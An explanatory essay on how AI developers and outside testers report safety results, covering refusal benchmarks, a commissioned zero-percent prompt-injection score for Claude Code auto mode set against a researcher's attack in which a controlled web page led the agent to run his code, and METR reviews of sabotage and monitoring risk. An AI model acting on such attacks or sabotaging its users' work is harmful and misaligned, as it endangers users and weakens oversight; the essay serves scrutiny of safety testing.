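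Across 26 chat models, refusal scores had a correlation of −0.18 with capability, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. Among base models, which had not yet had chat training, the correlation for direct requests was −0.66, so more capable models were more likely to give harmful help. Chat training appears to have removed most of that correlation, although the two sets of models were not identical. A high refusal rate therefore reflects deliberate work by developers, who deserve some credit for it.

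But the correlation doesn't reveal whether a model was tuned to the style of the test, and Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. The WMDP result points to another limit, which is that more capable models know more that could help with weapons. A developer whose models keep a 99% refusal rate from one generation to the next may therefore be selling a product that does more damage each time its safeguards fail.

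Ren and colleagues also describe a misleading safety result that Google DeepMind published. It consisted of scores on the easier questions in BBQ, a test of social bias. A model can answer these questions just by understanding the text, and BBQ's designers included them as a comparison for the harder, ambiguous ones. Scores on the easier questions had a correlation of 0.77 with ability, and Ren and colleagues call it a mistake to report them as a safety result. Elsewhere they list public relations as one cause of safetywashing, writing that companies report such measures "to project an image of responsible AI development", but they did not study anyone's motives.

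### Figures from before and after safeguards

Judging the risk of misuse requires knowing what a model could help with if its safeguards failed, and how often they do fail. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI's 2025 comparison, examined whether companies had published both kinds of information for dangerous subjects such as chemical and biological weapons.

| Model | Ability before safeguards | Behaviour after safeguards |
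|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 | Yes, from a "low-refusal" version that Anthropic did not define | No |
| Google Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, with little detail about method |
| Alibaba Qwen-2.5 | No | Basic tests only |
| DeepSeek R1 | No | No |

Meta said only that it had detected no meaningful uplift from Llama 3.1. OpenAI had the most complete record for o1, but it launched Deep Research, which ran on the newer o3 model, before publishing o3's system card.

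The researchers then showed why one figure is not enough. They could not get versions of the models without safeguards, so they estimated what each model knew by using chemistry questions from WMDP that were mild enough not to trigger refusals. They rewrote the same questions as realistic dangerous requests to see how often each model would help.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests fulfilled |
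|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous when judged only by their knowledge. Refusal rates alone make o1 look about as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although anyone who got past o1's safeguards would have had a more knowledgeable assistant. FAR.AI presents this comparison as a demonstration, and multiple-choice questions are a rough guide to how much a model could help an attacker. Even so, if a company publishes only the more flattering result, readers can't work out the other.

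Reporting has improved since then, at least at the two companies that reported most in 2025. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states how much effort outside attackers spent, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes its measure for repeated attempts.

The two cards are still hard to compare. Each company wrote its own requests and graded the answers against its own policies, so a model could score better because its developer forbids less. Neither company's main figures include production safeguards. FAR.AI's leaderboard is a better basis for comparison because FAR.AI tested products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with the same requests and jailbreaks.

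### A commissioned score of 0.00%

In August 2026, a company published a perfect security score, and an outside researcher successfully attacked the product within three weeks. The attacks targeted an AI agent through material it reads while working. In the usual form, called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file and the agent obeys them. The victim is the agent's user, so the test did not measure refusal of harmful requests. But the company had the same reasons to want a good result as it would in a refusal test, and both the company and the researcher published their figures.

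Anthropic was about to make "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most subscribers. In this mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test it with 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic published this beside the result for a competitor's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, against which 5.83% of the attacks succeeded in a similar mode of Codex.

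On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that his attack succeeded 60% to 80% of the time against Opus 5 in auto mode. He asked the agent to summarise a web page he controlled, and it ran his code on the user's computer. He describes his sample as small, but even a very small one would rule out a success rate near zero for this attack. For example, four successes in five tries would give a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 99%.

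Both results can be accurate. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate for attacks like Trajectory's could still be as high as 0.4%. If the ten repeats of each scenario always had the same result, there were effectively only 72 tests, and the limit rises to about 4%. Neither limit applies to a different kind of attack, such as Rehberger's, which he designed for this product. GAO's investigators could also tailor their attempts to the product, an advantage over the prewritten prompts that failed on all four chatbots.

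The commissioned test also had little power to show what auto mode adds, because nearly all the attacks failed without it. Without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, or about two times in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. Trajectory had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and they were evidently too weak for the new ones.

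Willison (2026), a programmer, first described Rehberger's attack as prompt injection. He later accepted a reader's correction that the model had made an unsafe choice in an environment the attacker had prepared, without following any hidden instructions. If prompt injection requires hidden instructions, 0.00% could remain the correct figure for it even if an attacker took over the user's computer this way. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. That answer may have a sound technical basis, but it also shows how much a failure rate depends on who defines failure.

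Anthropic also disclosed weaknesses in auto mode. The same post reports that the classifier missed 7% of attacks devised by Apollo Research, another outside tester, down from 12% before Anthropic strengthened it. In a separate study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode let through 11% of clearly dangerous commands, while the testers approved 86%. The post also notes that OpenAI had released a new version of its competing safeguard the week before, which could change the comparison.

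Perfect scores tend to get more attention than the figures around them. The Decoder reported another zero, from the Opus 5 system card, under a headline suggesting that the model may have solved prompt injection in browsers. That result covered 129 scenarios and required auto mode. The same article reports that in a more general test by Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on the model succeeded within 15 attempts.

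### Who pays and informs the testers

An outside tester that hopes for more work also has a reason not to embarrass its client. Trajectory Labs worked for Anthropic on both the auto mode test and the attacks on Fable 5.1, though nothing suggests that it held back. A client also decides what to commission and, unless the contract provides otherwise, what to publish.

Gray Swan avoids part of this problem with its public tracker. Its own researchers write the benchmarks, and it says it publishes every result, which would prevent a developer from dropping a bad one. It also has an independence policy, which would be most useful if it stopped developers from paying for their entries or delaying them, but the policy is still the company's own promise. Gray Swan works for several of the developers it ranks and sells security products for AI models, so it benefits when buyers worry about safety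 and when developers stay on good terms with it.

Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind its Safety Index with 26 named partners, led by NVIDIA and Microsoft. Both companies build AI models, as do other partners such as AI21, NAVER and Reflection. The partners also include Gray Swan and two companies that sell security products, CrowdStrike and HiddenLayer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list, which removes some of the most obvious conflicts of interest.

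The partners influence what the index covers. The first version tests areas such as cyberattacks, weapons, self-harm and child safety. It leaves out matters of judgment, which explains why it omits bias. That rule does not explain why it also omits non-consensual sexual imagery, which few people would defend and which Artificial Analysis lists for a future version. The reason may be practical, since testing images requires different methods. But companies that buy and sell AI models may not worry about the same harms as the people those models could hurt.

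METR depends on developers for access to unpublished evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work. Anthropic showed METR the full text, including five passages left out of the public version, and METR commented on the redactions in its published review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which also covers Google, Meta and OpenAI, goes further, with a formal statement that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can't check what a company removed, but a reviewer who has seen it can tell them whether it mattered.

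In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but examples missing from the public version led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review concerned the models' own conduct, not misuse by customers, but it is direct evidence that a company's public account can make a safeguard look better than the full record does. Readers know about this gap only because Anthropic let METR see the record and METR was free to comment.

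Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation depends on the company's consent. In an October essay, *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether this approach will lead to meaningful oversight. A developer that dislikes a reviewer's conclusions could presumably choose another reviewer next time.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose their own auditors comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). State rules required highly polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

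The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers made several changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

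Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the independent measurements put the share at about 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which honest errors would not explain. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard. The better information also led plants in that group to cut their pollution.

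The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements. The comparison with AI is also limited, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney again, while two competent testers can get very different results from the same chatbot. The law limits what a plant may emit but sets no permitted rate of harmful answers. AI testers also depend on their reputations with researchers and the press, which may keep them more honest than an auditor whose report only a regulator reads.

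These differences make an AI audit harder to check, which gives more reason to worry about who chooses the auditor. AI companies could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign testers at random from an approved list and have a second team repeat a random sample of the tests. A developer could then no longer reward a lenient tester with more work. But few testers have the skill to attack a well-defended product, so random assignment from a long list might lower the quality of the tests.

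### Bad results that companies publish, and good reasons to withhold

Developers do publish results that hurt them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on Anthropic's own risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. The public learned of this gap because Anthropic disclosed it. A refusal benchmark or a covert test of the public product would not have revealed it, because it affected only contractors.

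A company may also have commercial reasons to be candid about poor results. A poor result does less damage when the company discloses it than when a journalist does, and a record of honest reporting makes the company's good results more believable. These incentives are probably strongest for companies that sell themselves on safety, and weaker for those whose customers mainly want low prices or few refusals.

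Some developers also pay people to find weaknesses. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a universal jailbreak for the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent. Participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts and findings. Such a programme helps the company fix its product, and the secrecy keeps a working jailbreak from spreading. But the secrecy also lets the company decide whether outsiders learn how many people tried, how many succeeded and how long they took.

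Security is a good reason to withhold methods, but a weak reason to withhold totals once the developer has had time to make repairs. A company that cites security to withhold totals indefinitely is more likely to be protecting its reputation.

### Rules on disclosure and outside auditors

The law has begun to limit developers' choice over what to publish. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. They can remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

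These duties would make it harder to omit a whole subject, as several companies did in FAR.AI's comparison. But they don't require a developer to use a particular test or to report how many attempts its testers made, so a company could accurately summarise a weak test and still comply. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes most ordinary misuse, such as fraud against individuals.

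Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions, and to send the AI Office a detailed report on each one. The public may see only a summary. This protects sensitive details, but buyers still have to compare products using what the companies choose to release.

Outside auditing is about to become more common in the United States. Reuters reports that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI division makes Grok. The agreement carries out voluntary commitments the companies signed at the White House in September.

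Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the companies will pick their auditors before they know the standards. They will also be hiring the people who examine them, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system. The Gujarat results suggest three terms that would make these audits more credible: a fee that doesn't depend on the findings, a second team that repeats part of the work, and a required change of auditors after a fixed period.
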